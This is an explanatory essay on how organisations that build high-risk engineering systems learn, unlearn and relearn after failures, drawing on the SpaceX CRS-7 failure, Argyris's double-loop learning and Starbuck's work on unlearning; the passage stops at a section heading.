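# How organisations that build high-risk engineering systems learn, unlearn and relearn after failures

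## What an organisation learns from a failure, and where it keeps it

A company, agency or navy learns from a failure when it changes how it works as a result. When a part breaks, engineers can replace only that part, or they can also change the rule used to approve it, which keeps out other faulty parts that the old rule would have allowed. Much of the evidence on how well organisations do this comes from aviation, spaceflight, submarines and nuclear power, where one failure can kill people or destroy years of work. AI developers have faced the same choice since a run of incidents in 2025 and 2026.

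### One accident, two lessons

On 28 June 2015, a Falcon 9 rocket built by the American company SpaceX broke up a little over two minutes after launch while carrying cargo to the International Space Station on the CRS-7 mission. Three weeks later, SpaceX reported in its *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015) a preliminary finding that a strut, a metal support inside the upper stage's liquid oxygen tank, had failed under 2,000 pounds of force, although it was certified to withstand 10,000. SpaceX stopped using those struts and promised extra audits to ensure that the parts it received performed as certified.

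NASA, the customer, had its own engineers review the accident. In the *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018), they accepted as credible SpaceX's account that a strut broke, the helium bottle it was holding tore loose and shot upwards through the oxygen, and the tank burst. SpaceX thought a material defect was the most probable cause of the strut's failure, but the reviewers thought manufacturing damage or faulty installation was just as credible. Their key technical finding was a design error. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade cast steel eye bolt where the rocket depended on it, at cryogenic temperatures, without adequate screening or load testing. It had also disregarded the manufacturer's recommended safety factor of 4:1, which limits the load to a quarter of the part's strength.

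The same habit turned up elsewhere in the rocket. SpaceX had bought commercial wire ropes to support an oxygen pipe and had overlooked the maker's caution to order pre-stretched rope wherever length matters. The ropes had nothing to do with the accident. New struts would have left them exactly as they were, and an audit of parts against their certificates might well have passed them, because the trouble lay in what the engineers had ordered. One NASA recommendation covered both ropes and bolt: look harder at how engineers choose commercial parts, and at what the manufacturers advise. (SpaceX did act on this. By the last flight of that rocket version, in January 2016, SpaceX and NASA had corrected or mitigated every credible cause and technical finding.)

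The case illustrates most of the vocabulary. An *incident* is an unwanted event in which a system or its safeguards failed, with or without serious harm. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, uses the word about as broadly and reserves "accident" for an incident with a non-trivial loss. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. If an eye bolt had cracked on an earlier flight but held until the engine shut down, that would have been a near miss.

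*Single-loop learning* corrects an error without changing the goals and assumptions behind the practice. Swapping the struts was single-loop learning. More surprisingly, so were the audits, since they kept the assumption that a part which meets its certificate is fit to fly. *Double-loop learning*, a term that Chris Argyris and Donald Schön brought into the study of organisations, corrects the error by changing the goals or assumptions. Here that means dropping the assumption that an industrial certificate is enough to qualify a part for a rocket.

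*Unlearning* is deliberately giving up an established practice or belief because it no longer holds, as when engineers stop approving bolts based on a certificate. *Relearning* is replacing it with a new practice, such as load tests under flight conditions, or recovering a practice that people had forgotten. *Forgetting* is losing useful knowledge unintentionally. If, ten years later, everyone who remembers the strut has left and a new team picks a bolt from a catalogue because the data sheet looks fine, the organisation has forgotten, even if the accident report is still on a server.

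### Routines as memory

Only people draw inferences, yet an organisation can know things that its present staff never found out. The usual explanation comes from Levitt and March (1988), who in *Organizational Learning* describe organisations as "encoding inferences from history into routines that guide behavior". A *routine* is a repeated, shared way of doing a task, but Levitt and March also use the word for forms, rules, procedures and technologies, and for the beliefs and culture that surround them. Routines do not depend on the particular people who carry them out, and they can survive considerable staff turnover. This suggests that one practical test of whether an organisation has learned from an accident is whether a newcomer who had never heard of it would do the job differently from a newcomer in the year before it happened.

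The lesson of CRS-7 could be kept in several places. One is the memory of the engineers who worked through the flight data. Much of what they know will never be written down, because recording experience takes time and money, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. Levitt and March add that passing knowledge on to newcomers tends to fail when many arrive at once, which is a risk for any fast-growing organisation.

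A written procedure, such as a checklist step requiring a load test, remains after the people who learned the lesson have left, but it doesn't preserve the history behind it. An engineer who comes across the step years later can't tell whether it prevents an explosion or addresses the quirks of a supplier long out of business, and may drop it to save a week. Design standards apply even more widely, since a required safety factor also covers parts that nobody has drawn yet, but exceptions can weaken them. Organisations often declare that an exception sets no precedent, which keeps the rule stable and allows some flexibility, but exceptions can accumulate while the written standard stays the same.

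Tools can hold a lesson too. Purchasing software could block every order for a flight-critical part that lacks a test record. Levitt and March are wary of that kind of reliability because automatic retrieval removes the erratic checking and accidental experiments through which people find out that a rule has stopped making sense. Finally, the structure of the organisation can hold a lesson. An office with the power to reject parts makes a policy somebody's job, and that person will defend it, sometimes too zealously. If a reorganisation abolishes the office, the policy loses its defender and may not last much longer.

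### Too few failures to learn from

All of this applies beyond rockets. An engineering system is high-risk, in the sense used here, if its parts are tightly coupled and its failures are severe but too rare for anyone to learn by trial and error.

Where experience is plentiful, organisations improve without much theory. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft factories from the 1930s and the Second World War, in which the labour needed for each airframe fell as the number already built rose, approximately as

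C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the labour cost of the first airframe, C_n that of the nth, and *a* a constant that sets how fast the cost falls. If *a* is 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth. The formula needs a large n, and factories have one. They also get their feedback quickly, and a badly built wing on the factory floor is cheap next to a lost aircraft.

SpaceX had few launches to learn from before CRS-7; Digital Trends counted essentially 18 successes in a row. If every launch had carried the same independent 15 per cent chance of failure, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the record could barely exclude a rocket that unreliable. Several thousand struts had also flown without trouble, but each launch exposed several hundred at once. If any one of them could destroy the rocket, their record doesn't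 reduce the uncertainty about the next launch.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) gives a mathematical basis for this difficulty. It considers a sample of independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the chance that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen. It proves that no method can estimate that chance to within a given proportion of its true value for every possible distribution, so one has to assume something about the distribution first. Real accidents are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the theorem applies only by analogy, and if anything the real situation is worse. Engineers get their assumptions from physics, load tests and safety factors, and a long run of successes may not reveal that one of those assumptions is wrong.

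Tight coupling makes learning harder. Cooke summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are a normal product of systems whose parts can interact in many ways (interactive complexity) and in which a change in one part spreads quickly to the rest (tight coupling). On CRS-7, 0.893 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the loss of all data, too little time for anyone to catch the error halfway and learn from it. The evidence for the theory as a whole is weaker. Cooke describes a study of 36 oil refineries in which the more complex ones tended to spill hazardous materials more often, but notes that a refinery that is poor at learning from incidents will also report fewer of them. A rival school, high-reliability theory, holds that good organisational practice can prevent serious accidents even if small ones are normal.

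*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the classic statement of the learning problem. An organisation may have only one disaster to learn from, or none, and its members still have to draw conclusions. They need an interpretation that is correct, and they need to agree on it or nobody will act on it, but they can agree on one that is wrong. SpaceX and NASA studied the same second of data from the same accident and reached different conclusions about its cause. If SpaceX had been the only investigator, everyone could have agreed that the cause was a defective strut.

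March and colleagues describe two ways to learn more when events are so rare: experience each event more richly, and simulate experience that history has not provided. NASA's reviewers did some of both. They reconstructed the failure millisecond by millisecond and accounted for all but nine of 115 telemetry indications. They also had a test chamber built to check a rival explanation, that leaking oxygen had warmed up and boiled over in a pipe, and two weeks of tests showed that there was too little heat for this to happen. Levitt and March warn that such imagined histories have their own errors, but a test chamber can catch some of them.

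*Experiencing the Improbable*, a later paper on rare events, distinguishes between treating a rare event as a frequency and treating it as an occasion for making sense of things. The loss of CRS-7, one in 19 launches, is almost useless as a frequency, but it revealed a great deal about how SpaceX approved parts. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that people can learn even without unwanted events, because everyday work already shows slow changes and weak signals to anyone who pays attention. That seems partly right for CRS-7. Photographs of the finished stage showed no visible flaw, so routine inspection would probably have missed the bad strut, but someone who had read the purchasing records and the manufacturers' advice could have found the bad practice before launch.

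### The failure cycle

Many organisations go through a *failure cycle* of failure, reform, fading attention and renewed failure. The cycle has seven steps, and learning can stop at any of them. The steps do not always happen in order. SpaceX, for example, stopped using the struts while its investigation was still running.

1. Warning. Small failures often precede the large one. Cooke notes nine earlier incidents of O-ring seal failure before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. The step breaks when the news doesn't travel, and Surfing Complexity's *You’re missing your near misses* (2025), a post on a software reliability blog, suggests why: an event with no impact is likely to be known to only a handful of people. It also breaks when people hear the news and file it under success. In the experiments of *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, participants, NASA staff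 among them, rated project managers who had narrowly escaped failure about as well as managers who had succeeded.

2. Failure. Somebody has to call it that. An exploded rocket leaves no choice, but many outcomes do, and Levitt and March observe that decision-makers can often reinterpret their objectives until even a large shortfall counts as success.

3. Investigation. Investigators work out what happened, set it down in a *post-incident review* (the organisation's own written analysis) and order *corrective actions*, specific changes meant to prevent a recurrence. They may stop at a comfortable cause. Leaders are inclined to blame failures on other people or outside forces, according to Levitt and March, and a material defect points to the supplier where a design error points to SpaceX. That doesn't discredit SpaceX's finding, which NASA also thought credible. It is a good reason to have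 a second team.

4. Revised assumption. Someone names the belief that let the fault through and replaces it. This is easy to skip, because an organisation can rewrite a lot of procedures without disturbing the beliefs underneath. More audits against the same certificates would have been an instance.

5. Discarded practice. The old way of working has to stop, and people are good at the old way. Levitt and March call the danger a competency trap: long use makes an inferior procedure perform well, so the better one never gets enough use to show its worth. Struts of this kind had flown on every previous Falcon 9, and a new approval process would have started with no record at all.

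6. New practice. It has to get out of the report and into the procedures, standards, tools and job descriptions that people actually use. Haste can spoil this step as well as neglect. If managers change the work again before anyone has understood the effect of the last change, the likely result is random drift, with no improvement to show for the effort.

7. Fading attention. The new practice works, so nothing happens, and after enough uneventful years the precaution looks like a waste. Musk himself, as Digital Trends reported, thought complacency after a run of successes a likely cause of the CRS-7 accident. Steady success gives credit to every routine in use, whether or not it contributed anything. People also recall most easily the routines they used recently or often, which is bad luck for a rule that guards against something rare. And feedback close at hand carries more weight than feedback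 from far away, a bias that *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* reviews: the week saved by skipping a load test shows up in this month's schedule, and the lost rocket may be years off and in another department's budget. Researchers have measured how quickly some kinds of knowledge decay. By the time the next warning comes, the people who receive it may have seen nothing but successes.

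## Questioning the assumptions behind a practice: double-loop learning

Organisations are good at measures like the extra parts audits that SpaceX promised after CRS-7. Argyris (1982) classed quality control systems, and even the audits of those systems, as tools for single-loop learning in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, a 1977 paper that a computing journal reprinted. Chris Argyris, who studied how managers reason, first at Yale and from 1971 at Harvard, spent two decades working with Donald Schön on why people so seldom question the standards that such systems enforce, and how they might learn to.

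### What people say they do, and what they do

Argyris and Schön start from a "theory of action" with three parts, set out in *Theory in Practice* (1974). *Governing variables* are the things a person tries to keep within acceptable limits, such as cost, a safety margin or their standing with the boss. *Action strategies* are what the person does to keep them there. *Consequences* are the results, intended or not, for the person and for others. An error is a mismatch between what the person intended and what happened.

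*Single and Double Loop Learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Robinson, describes a supervisor who wants to persuade an employee that his work is poor but also wants to spare his feelings. The supervisor praises most of the work, mentions his concerns briefly, and nothing changes. If he then looks for a better way to do both, that is single-loop learning, because his aims stay the same. In double-loop learning he would question the aims themselves, by asking whether any mixture of persuading and protecting can get bad news across.

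If someone asked this supervisor how he gives feedback, he would probably say "honestly". Argyris and Schön call such an answer his *espoused theory*. His *theory-in-use* is what governs his behaviour, and they think he is mostly unaware of it. In his 1991 article *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, Argyris warns that interviews and questionnaires collect espoused theories. A survey that tried to measure an organisation's openness by asking engineers whether they would stop an unsafe launch would have the same weakness.

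Some social scientists objected from the start that only individuals learn, and Argyris and Schön (1996), in *Organizational learning II*, recall that the phrase "organizational learning" sounded mystical to them. In their 1978 book, quoted in Smith (2013), *Chris Argyris*, Argyris and Schön had argued that each member has a partial picture of how the whole organisation works, and that members also share public "maps" of it. The organisation learns from one person's discovery only if the discovery changes those pictures or maps.

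The usual illustration of the two loops is a thermostat. A thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit does single-loop learning because it turns the heat on and off without examining why it has that setting. In the 1991 article, Argyris illustrates double-loop learning by imagining a thermostat that could ask why it is set at 68 and whether another temperature would heat the room more economically.

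Argyris's thermostat analogy is memorable but a bit misleading. Even a thermostat that could question its setting would keep the goal of heating the room, so a householder who only wants cheap warmth could call this single-loop learning. A changed setting is also weak evidence of double-loop learning, since people change settings out of habit. The analogy assumes that the thermostat measures the right quantity, which engineers often can't be sure they are doing. It also leaves out reputations, which cause most of the trouble in Argyris's account.

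### A test that keeps failing

In this invented example, a nuclear plant keeps a diesel generator to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails. Every month the crew starts the engine from cold, and it passes if it reaches full speed within 10 seconds. For the past three months it has taken 11 or 12 seconds.

The team cleans the injectors, adjusts the speed control and warms the oil before each start, and the time drops to 9 seconds. This is single-loop learning, with the pass mark as the governing variable, and it may be all the team needs to do. Robinson points out that adjusting the strategy is enough to correct some errors, although some writers treat double-loop learning as the better kind.

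Double-loop learning starts when someone asks why the engine has to start within 10 seconds. The limit exists because the reactor core overheats while the pumps are idle. The team redoes the calculation and finds that the pumps can safely stop for 40 seconds, but that the engine might then have to drive them for a whole day. The monthly test runs the engine for three minutes with no load, so a pass shows that it starts quickly, which matters less than anyone thought, and very little about whether it could run for a day. The team therefore replaces the test with a gentler start and a long run under full load.

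The same inquiry could have shown that 10 seconds was right, or too lax. This matters because a team that questions only the tests it is failing, and always finds the mark too strict, is just lowering its standards. Nakamura and Kijima's *Failure of Foresight*, a model of system failures for IT engineering, describes how that happens. Managers treat a failure as an ordinary fault inside their own system even though its cause lies outside it. Quick fixes help only for a while. Pressure to meet the goal keeps rising, so people lower the goal or report fewer incidents, and senior managers who check only the figures don't notice.

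Their double-loop remedies are to compare the current goal regularly with an ideal one, have the parties argue out who is responsible for what, and widen the boundary of the system until it includes the cause. The model consists of diagrams with arrows, so it doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. It does suggest checking whether the generator team based the new pass mark on the hazard or on what the engine could manage.

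### Model I: how an error becomes undiscussable

The team might not question the 10-second rule if, for example, the engineer who wrote it now runs the department. Argyris and Schön attribute this silence to a theory-in-use that nearly everyone adopts under threat, which they call *Model I*. It has four governing values: achieve the purpose as you have defined it, win and don't lose, suppress negative feelings, and be rational. To satisfy them, people try to control the task and the conversation on their own, and to protect themselves and others without asking whether the others want protection. They pass judgement without giving examples, treat their own views as obvious, and leave out embarrassing facts.

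A junior engineer at the plant reads the logs and decides that the chief cares more about passing than about safety. Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, describes this kind of reasoning as a ladder of inference. The bottom rung is what the chief said or did. The next is what most people in their culture would take that to mean, and the one above is the motive she attributes to the chief. She moves up the ladder so quickly that the motive feels like something she observed.

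She doesn't check her belief with him because she expects him to get defensive, and he might show her that she is wrong. Instead, she "eases in", as Argyris puts it, by asking whether he is happy with the test set-up. He senses an agenda and gives a short answer, which she takes as confirmation. Argyris calls this process self-sealing because her belief shapes how she treats him, his reaction supports the belief, and neither of them tests it. TECFA's teaching page *Double Loop Learning* gives another example from his work, in which a manager who thinks his staff are passive rewards submissive behaviour and then finds that they are passive.

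The monthly report then states that the generator meets its start requirement after adjustment, which is true but doesn't help anyone worried about endurance. Argyris describes a company where managers at every level "rounded out" the sentences in their reports, partly to avoid upsetting senior management and partly to protect themselves. This led to a multimillion-dollar error and the closure of major facilities. Lower-level managers had known about the error and could predict its consequences several years before the crisis became public.

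A habit like this is a *defensive routine*. It spares people embarrassment or threat, and in doing so keeps them from finding out what causes that embarrassment or threat. The generator's endurance has become undiscussable. Anyone who said in a meeting that the team avoids the subject would be accusing everyone present of hiding something, so people hide the avoidance too. In Argyris's phrase, the "undiscussability is itself undiscussable". The chief can't correct a problem he hasn't heard about, and because the meetings seem open, he has no reason to suspect that people are keeping anything from him.

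Even confident, senior people can keep quiet about problems. One team of senior professionals told Argyris that they had noticed poor coordination early in a project but said nothing because they were afraid of overstepping, were busy, and assumed that coordination was the responsible officer's job. The officer had cut back his time with the team because top management had asked him to take on extra work. He had agreed partly because he thought that such experienced people could manage themselves.

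Model I organisations do correct some errors. In his 1977 paper, Argyris lists errors that the relevant people know about, errors that pose little threat to anyone, and errors that would be more dangerous to hide than to admit. Other errors stay camouflaged, and a new control system can help to hide them. The top managers of a large newspaper, who mostly competed with one another, insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would calm things down. Argyris doubted this but helped them get the technical advice. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were now inside the new system, where they were harder to get at.

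### Model II, and why knowing it isn't enough

The alternative, *Model II*, has three governing values: valid information, free and informed choice, and internal commitment to the choice, including monitoring its results. People still argue for their positions, and may be as negative as the facts require, but they also invite others to test their arguments.

The junior engineer could follow Argyris's rules for doing this. She begins with the observable data, that the last twelve tests each ran for three minutes without load, and checks that the chief agrees. She says she takes this to mean that the tests show how fast the engine starts, and asks whether he reads it the same way. After he answers, she gives her judgement that anyone relying on this test would know nothing about endurance, which criticises the test rather than his motives. Finally, she asks where he thinks her reasoning goes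 wrong and how he feels about the way she has raised the issue. He may still disagree, but the disagreement is now about pump loads, which a calculation can settle.

According to Argyris, people who read such a conversation often find it obvious but can't produce one themselves. They have learned Model II as an espoused theory but still want to win. Some use its phrases to keep control, and he expects their colleagues to notice. He thinks the real skill takes about as long to learn as playing tennis well.

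He recommends writing down a difficult conversation, with one's unspoken thoughts in a column beside it, then putting it away for at least a week before analysing it as if a friend had written it. The aim is to find out which of those thoughts the other person needed to hear, and what stopped the writer from saying them.

### What Argyris observed

Most of the evidence comes from written cases, recorded meetings and long advisory engagements. In the best-documented case, an executive called Y has to tell X, an older fellow executive, that X's work has been below standard for five years. Argyris gave seminar participants some of what Y said and asked how well Y had done. He then had them write out the conversation in which they would give Y their assessment, with their private thoughts alongside.

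One group was the 15 most senior officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation, including its chief executive. They judged that Y had been blunt and controlling, and that this was bound to make X defensive. When Argyris pointed out that saying this to Y would itself be blunt, they replied that they were too smart to say what they thought. In their written conversations, five told Y directly and ten approached the subject indirectly, with leading questions. As Argyris read them, all 15 treated Y in the controlling, judgmental way they had advised Y not to treat X, and seemed unaware of it. He reports the same result from 27 groups, with slightly under 1,000 people of both sexes and various ages, positions and cultures.

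The finding is striking, but it's worth looking at what the participants actually did. They wrote a conversation, and Y's replies were imaginary. Argyris decided what counted as controlling, and he concedes that the conclusion about easing in depends on whether his interpretation of its effect on Y is valid. He describes no comparison group. He also tells readers who try the exercise not to worry about remembering a conversation accurately because, if the theory is correct, they can only write what fits their theory-in-use. That makes it hard to see what a contrary result would look like. (He did ask readers with different answers to post them to him.)

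Recordings of real meetings are better evidence. Argyris studied management consultants for 15 years, and the 1991 article describes a review meeting at a leading firm. The manager had the meeting taped, brought in an outsider the team trusted, and invited the team to criticise him, which they did for about three hours. When he asked what mistakes they might have made, they blamed the clients and the managers, and the best suggestion anyone had was to "promise less". They said they had not raised these complaints during the project because they did not want to alienate the client or seem to whine.

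Double-loop learning was rare in Argyris's studies. According to Smith, Argyris claimed that almost all of his participants used Model I. In the 1977 paper, Argyris wrote that the learning system he described matched every organisation he and Schön had studied. He ended that paper without recommending a remedy because nobody had done the research needed to support one.

By 1982 he could report some successes. At one firm the top executives had split into "conservatives" and "liberals" over a new structure. Together they mapped the assumptions each side was making about the other and agreed a plan. The change went through faster than middle managers had expected; they had thought it would take years and had told their staff not to worry. At another firm all the top executives agreed on a policy of candour. Their own written cases then showed them that about half were following it, while the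 other half were approaching difficult points indirectly and denying that they were doing so.

Robinson agrees that double-loop learning is rare in both organisations and individuals, and gives three possible reasons. Argyris and Schön attribute the rarity to defensive reasoning. Systems theorists point to complexity, because outcomes are hard to measure, effects arrive late, and many causes interact. Cognitive psychologists point to a preference for information that confirms what people already believe. If defensiveness is the main obstacle at the plant, better conversations should help. But if the obstacle is that the grid has never failed for a whole day, a candid team could still be wrong about the generator, and would do better to spend its money on a long test under load.

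### Objections

In practice it can be hard to tell single-loop from double-loop learning. The thermostat example already has this problem, and Nakamura and Kijima accept that the same failure can be unforeseeable to one person and an ordinary fault to another, depending on where each draws the boundary of the system. Innovative Human Capital, a consultancy, describes double-loop learning as much cited but seldom operationalised. A partial solution is to use the term only in relation to a stated assumption. If the plant team writes down beforehand that a start within 10 seconds means the generator is ready, anyone can check later whether the team still believes it. This works less well for the assumptions Argyris cared about most, which are those nobody has noticed.

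The second complaint, which Smith raises, is that people sympathetic to the approach, largely Argyris and his associates, carried out most of the research. Robinson defends their interventions as tough tests, because a theory about how to make double-loop learning more likely can visibly fail when someone tries it. That defence is partly fair, but an adviser who designs an intervention, takes part in it and then reports the outcome has many chances to see what he hopes to see, and Argyris himself described how easily people do this. The evidence that intelligent, well-meaning people protect themselves when someone questions their work seems solid, but the claim that nearly everyone follows a single Model I is much less secure. Smith also distrusts models with two poles, because the interesting cases may lie in between.

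Other critics think the theory takes too little account of power. Smith cites writers who see organisations as coalitions of interest groups that set goals by bargaining. On this view, the chief engineer may understand the generator problem but prefer not to reopen a rule on which his promotion rested. Argyris and Schön partly address this in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, where they describe the "webs of interest" that grow up around familiar strategies and technologies, with General Motors and IBM among their examples. The 1977 paper also makes a structural argument. The managers furthest from the work carry the most responsibility for it and have to rely on abstract figures. Their subordinates find the resulting judgements unjust and doctor the information they send up, and senior managers respond by tightening control.

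Their remedies, though, are mostly about how people reason and talk, and they require senior managers to change first. Argyris chose this emphasis because he had found that good incentives were not enough to stop people being defensive. The consultants he studied were well paid, over 90 per cent of those at one company were highly satisfied with their jobs, and the manager in the taped meeting had asked for criticism, yet the team still defended itself. Incentives may still matter, because those consultants presumably depended on their managers for promotion. If an organisation trained the junior engineer in Model II but left the chief in charge of her career, speaking openly could still put that career at risk.

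The last objection is the most serious one for high-risk work, where people stay alive partly because they do routine things reliably. Argyris's own account of skill supports it. Because attention is limited, a skilled worker has to store a procedure and run it without thinking, which makes the procedure both useful and rigid. Argyris answers a narrower complaint, that Model II conversations take too long, by saying that his rules are only for double-loop issues and that in timed role-plays moderately competent speakers needed no longer than with Model I. That answer doesn't cover the risks of reopening a safety rule, which may confuse the crew and give anyone who finds the rule inconvenient a chance to challenge it.

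Separating the questioning from the work is one way to limit that drawback. Argyris wanted beginners to practise away from everyday pressures, where mistakes do little harm, and the same arrangement suits a power station. An operator who gets a start signal at three in the morning should follow the procedure, and the people responsible for it can debate it during the day, with the calculations in front of them. Somebody still has to decide which rules to question and how often, and Argyris offers little guidance on that.

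## Giving up an established practice: unlearning

In the invented power station, the team decided to replace a 10-second start test with a gentler start and a long run under load. But the old test is still in the manual, the monthly report has a box for its result, the crew has practised it for years, and the regulator may still ask for the number. Unless someone changes these things, a crew that is short of time will probably run the test it knows. Organisation theorists call making these changes *unlearning*. Some also make the stronger claim that an organisation must discard old knowledge before new knowledge can take hold, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

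### From Hedberg to Tsang and Zahra

The idea of unlearning came from studies of companies in trouble. Bo Hedberg and William Starbuck were colleagues in Berlin in the early 1970s and later worked with Paul Nystrom in Milwaukee. Starbuck told Nguyen (2017), in *The journey of organizational unlearning*, that they wanted to explain why firms failed to adapt. Managers were so attached to their current ways of operating that they often didn't see a change coming, and when it came they didn't know how to react. *Camping on Seesaws* (Hedberg, Nystrom and Starbuck, 1976) already discussed unlearning, but many later writers trace the idea to a chapter Hedberg published in 1981.

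Hedberg defined unlearning as "discarding obsolete and misleading knowledge". He thought that a problem usually triggers unlearning, and that bad news prompts people to change far more than good news does. Drawing on psychology, he thought that individuals, too, have to unlearn explicitly. Starbuck disagreed about individuals. He thought they can record new knowledge on top of the old and let the old fade.

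Nystrom and Starbuck argued in "To avoid organizational crises, unlearn" (1984) that organisations must unlearn before they can learn. Starbuck (1996) explains in *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies* that people's current beliefs shape what they notice. They overlook or explain away contrary evidence, so they have to start doubting their beliefs before they can take in anything new. Hierarchy makes this worse, because people exaggerate good news and play down bad news when they report to their superiors. Senior managers are therefore often the last to doubt, and they can block their subordinates' proposals.

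Eric Tsang and Shaker Zahra (2008) treated unlearning as a deliberate process distinct from learning. In *Organizational learning and unlearning*, a study of joint ventures, Tsang defines it as discarding old routines to make way for new ones. Discarding a routine is easier to observe than unlearning in Hedberg's sense, because an outsider can more easily check whether a factory still follows a routine than whether its managers still believe something.

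These writers also disagree about *forgetting*. Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips class unlearning as a type of forgetting, while Tsang and Zahra keep the two apart because they work differently and have different consequences. The separation seems right for engineering. Starbuck's examples of unlearning are deliberate acts, such as selling machinery, ending training programmes, destroying procedure manuals and giving less influence to people whose expertise has dated. An organisation can forget without anyone deciding that it should, for example when the last person who understood a valve retires. Easterby-Smith and Lyles argue in *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* that forgetting can benefit a company in the right circumstances.

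Some cases involve both forgetting and unlearning. When an engineer drops a load test whose purpose nobody remembers, the organisation has forgotten the reason for the test and then deliberately given up the practice. Dropping the test looks sensible only because the organisation has forgotten the reason for it.

### What keeps an old practice in place

From the mid-1970s, the Swedish navy hunted Soviet submarines off its coast with grenades, depth charges and remote-controlled mines. None of its dozens of searches a year captured a submarine. The only one it captured, in 1981, had run aground because of a navigation error. In July 1987, almost three weeks into one hunt, the seal expert Tero Harkonen suggested that the navy might be chasing young seals at play, but the navy carried on for another ten days. In February 1995, the defence chief announced that new underwater microphones, acquired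 in 1992, had shown that swimming minks sound like submarines.

Past success usually protects a practice, since people rarely discard a method that seems to give reasonable results. A practice can also survive repeated failure if people have a ready explanation for it. The navy had no successes, but nobody expected a small country to catch Soviet submarines, so, as Starbuck tells it, people took each failure as confirmation of the enemy's skill.

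The sailors' expertise also kept the submarine hunts going. The navy had trained them to interpret certain sounds as submarines and rising bubbles as divers, but had not prepared them to recognise signs of animals. Starbuck thinks technical experts may resist new ideas more than most people because their speciality brings them income and status and narrows what they notice.

Organisations also build practices into things that stay in place when people change their minds. Starbuck's examples in his interview with Nguyen include factories, machines, manuals, job descriptions, hiring criteria and training. Firms borrow heavily to build specialised plants based on predictions of how long the plants will be useful, and those predictions are often wrong. These practices depend on one another. The 10-second start might appear in the pump calculation, the operators' exam and the list of spare parts,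 and an engineer who changes one has to change the others or explain the mismatch.

Managers' concern for their own careers may be the hardest obstacle to unlearning. In some of the failing companies, top managers knew they had no idea how to save the business. They were in their fifties or sixties and unlikely to find another job of equal standing, so they stayed and usually hid the company's condition, for example with misleading financial reports. Better evidence would not have helped much in these companies, because the managers who had to act on it already knew the business was in trouble.

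### Ways of removing it

An authority can withdraw the approval or the tool that a practice depends on. Starbuck's history of American steamboats shows what happens when it can't. After a boiler explosion in 1816, boilers blew up on 230 steamboats over the next thirty years. Congress passed a law in 1838 that required inspections, but the law provided no inspectors and let a boat that failed its inspection keep sailing. Many more exploded. Only in 1852 did Congress create an agency with powers of enforcement. The worst explosion of all, which killed at least 1,200 people, came in 1865, and Starbuck gives no accident rates for before and after 1852. His account is good evidence that a rule without the power to withdraw approval fails, and weaker evidence that the power works. (Aviation authorities have that power over aircraft designs, and used it when they replaced their rules on metal fatigue.)

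Workers still know how to use a tool after it is taken away. Leeds University Business School's *The importance of unlearning* argues that old and new knowledge coexist in workers' minds, so managers have to win their trust and consent for the new process. A crew that thinks the new generator test is pointless could keep timing the start with a wristwatch.

Managers can also stop the work while they replace the practice, as the AI developer Anthropic says it did in 2026 with some of the automatically scored tasks on which it trains its models. Starbuck describes research that indirectly supports this approach, by Marcie Tyre and Wanda Orlikowski, who studied how people adapt new production processes. They found that 60 per cent of the adaptation took place in the first two and a half months. Another 23 per cent came in a burst that began about eleven months after the introduction, when something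 such as new equipment or new staff interrupted the routine. In between, users had got used to the defects. An interruption can therefore make people think again, although these were not planned halts, and the people were adjusting a new process rather than giving up an old one.

Organisations can't always stop an established practice outright. A reactor, for example, needs cooling even when the cooling procedure is in doubt. *Unlearning Troubled Business Models* follows two organisations that gave up their old business models more gradually. They recognised that the old model was in trouble, tried to revive it, ran it alongside a new one and finally reduced it to a minor role. Running both costs more, but keeps the old model available if the new one fails.

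The other three methods all appear in one story about naval gunnery. In 1899, gunners on five US Navy ships fired at an old hulk for five minutes and hit it twice. Six years later, one gunner fired at a small target for one minute and hit it fifteen times. The better sights, gears and aiming techniques came from a British officer, Percy Scott. William Sims, an American officer, tried them on his own ship, liked the results and reported them to Washington. The naval bureaus ignored him, and then the Bureau of Ordnance offered a mathematical proof that the method could not work, though Sims and Scott were already using it. After two years, Sims wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who made him Inspector of Target Practice.

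Sims's trial is an example of treating a practice as an experiment. Starbuck argues that people who see their work that way limit the losses from failure, watch the results closely and have less pride at stake. His own example is a chemist at 3M who put far more of one ingredient into a mixture than convention allowed and found the adhesive later used in Post-it notes. Both experiments worked, so they can't show how often an experiment leads an organisation to drop a practice, and Sims's did not do so until Roosevelt stepped in.

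Starbuck advises people who hear warnings from dissenters to assume that every warning is at least partly valid, look for independent signs that the source is credible, estimate what would follow if the warning were true, and test the warnings with high stakes. He adds that fanciful warnings deserve the most attention because their stakes are usually highest. This advice might not have helped the Swedish navy, which spent twenty years attending to a high-stakes warning that there was a submarine in the bay. The useful part of the advice is to test the warning, which the navy could not do well until it had better microphones.

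Changing the people in charge is the method with the most supporting cases. Sims's promotion is one, and Starbuck points out that a different party was governing Sweden by the time the defence ministry admitted its mistake. Some of the failing companies changed nothing until outside investors took them over. In the Swedish case, however, the effect of the new government cannot be separated from the effects of the Soviet Union's collapse and the navy's new microphones, because all three changes came within a few years. The method also takes a lot of resources, and Starbuck told Nguyen that some companies did not survive because the period of unlearning used up too many of theirs. In *Organizational learning and unlearning*, Starbuck (2017) calls that period demoralising and harmful. He also says that the most important contributions to this research have been case studies of organisations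 in serious crises. Researchers who start from a crisis see few of the firms that changed their practices quietly and kept their managers.

### Is it just learning?

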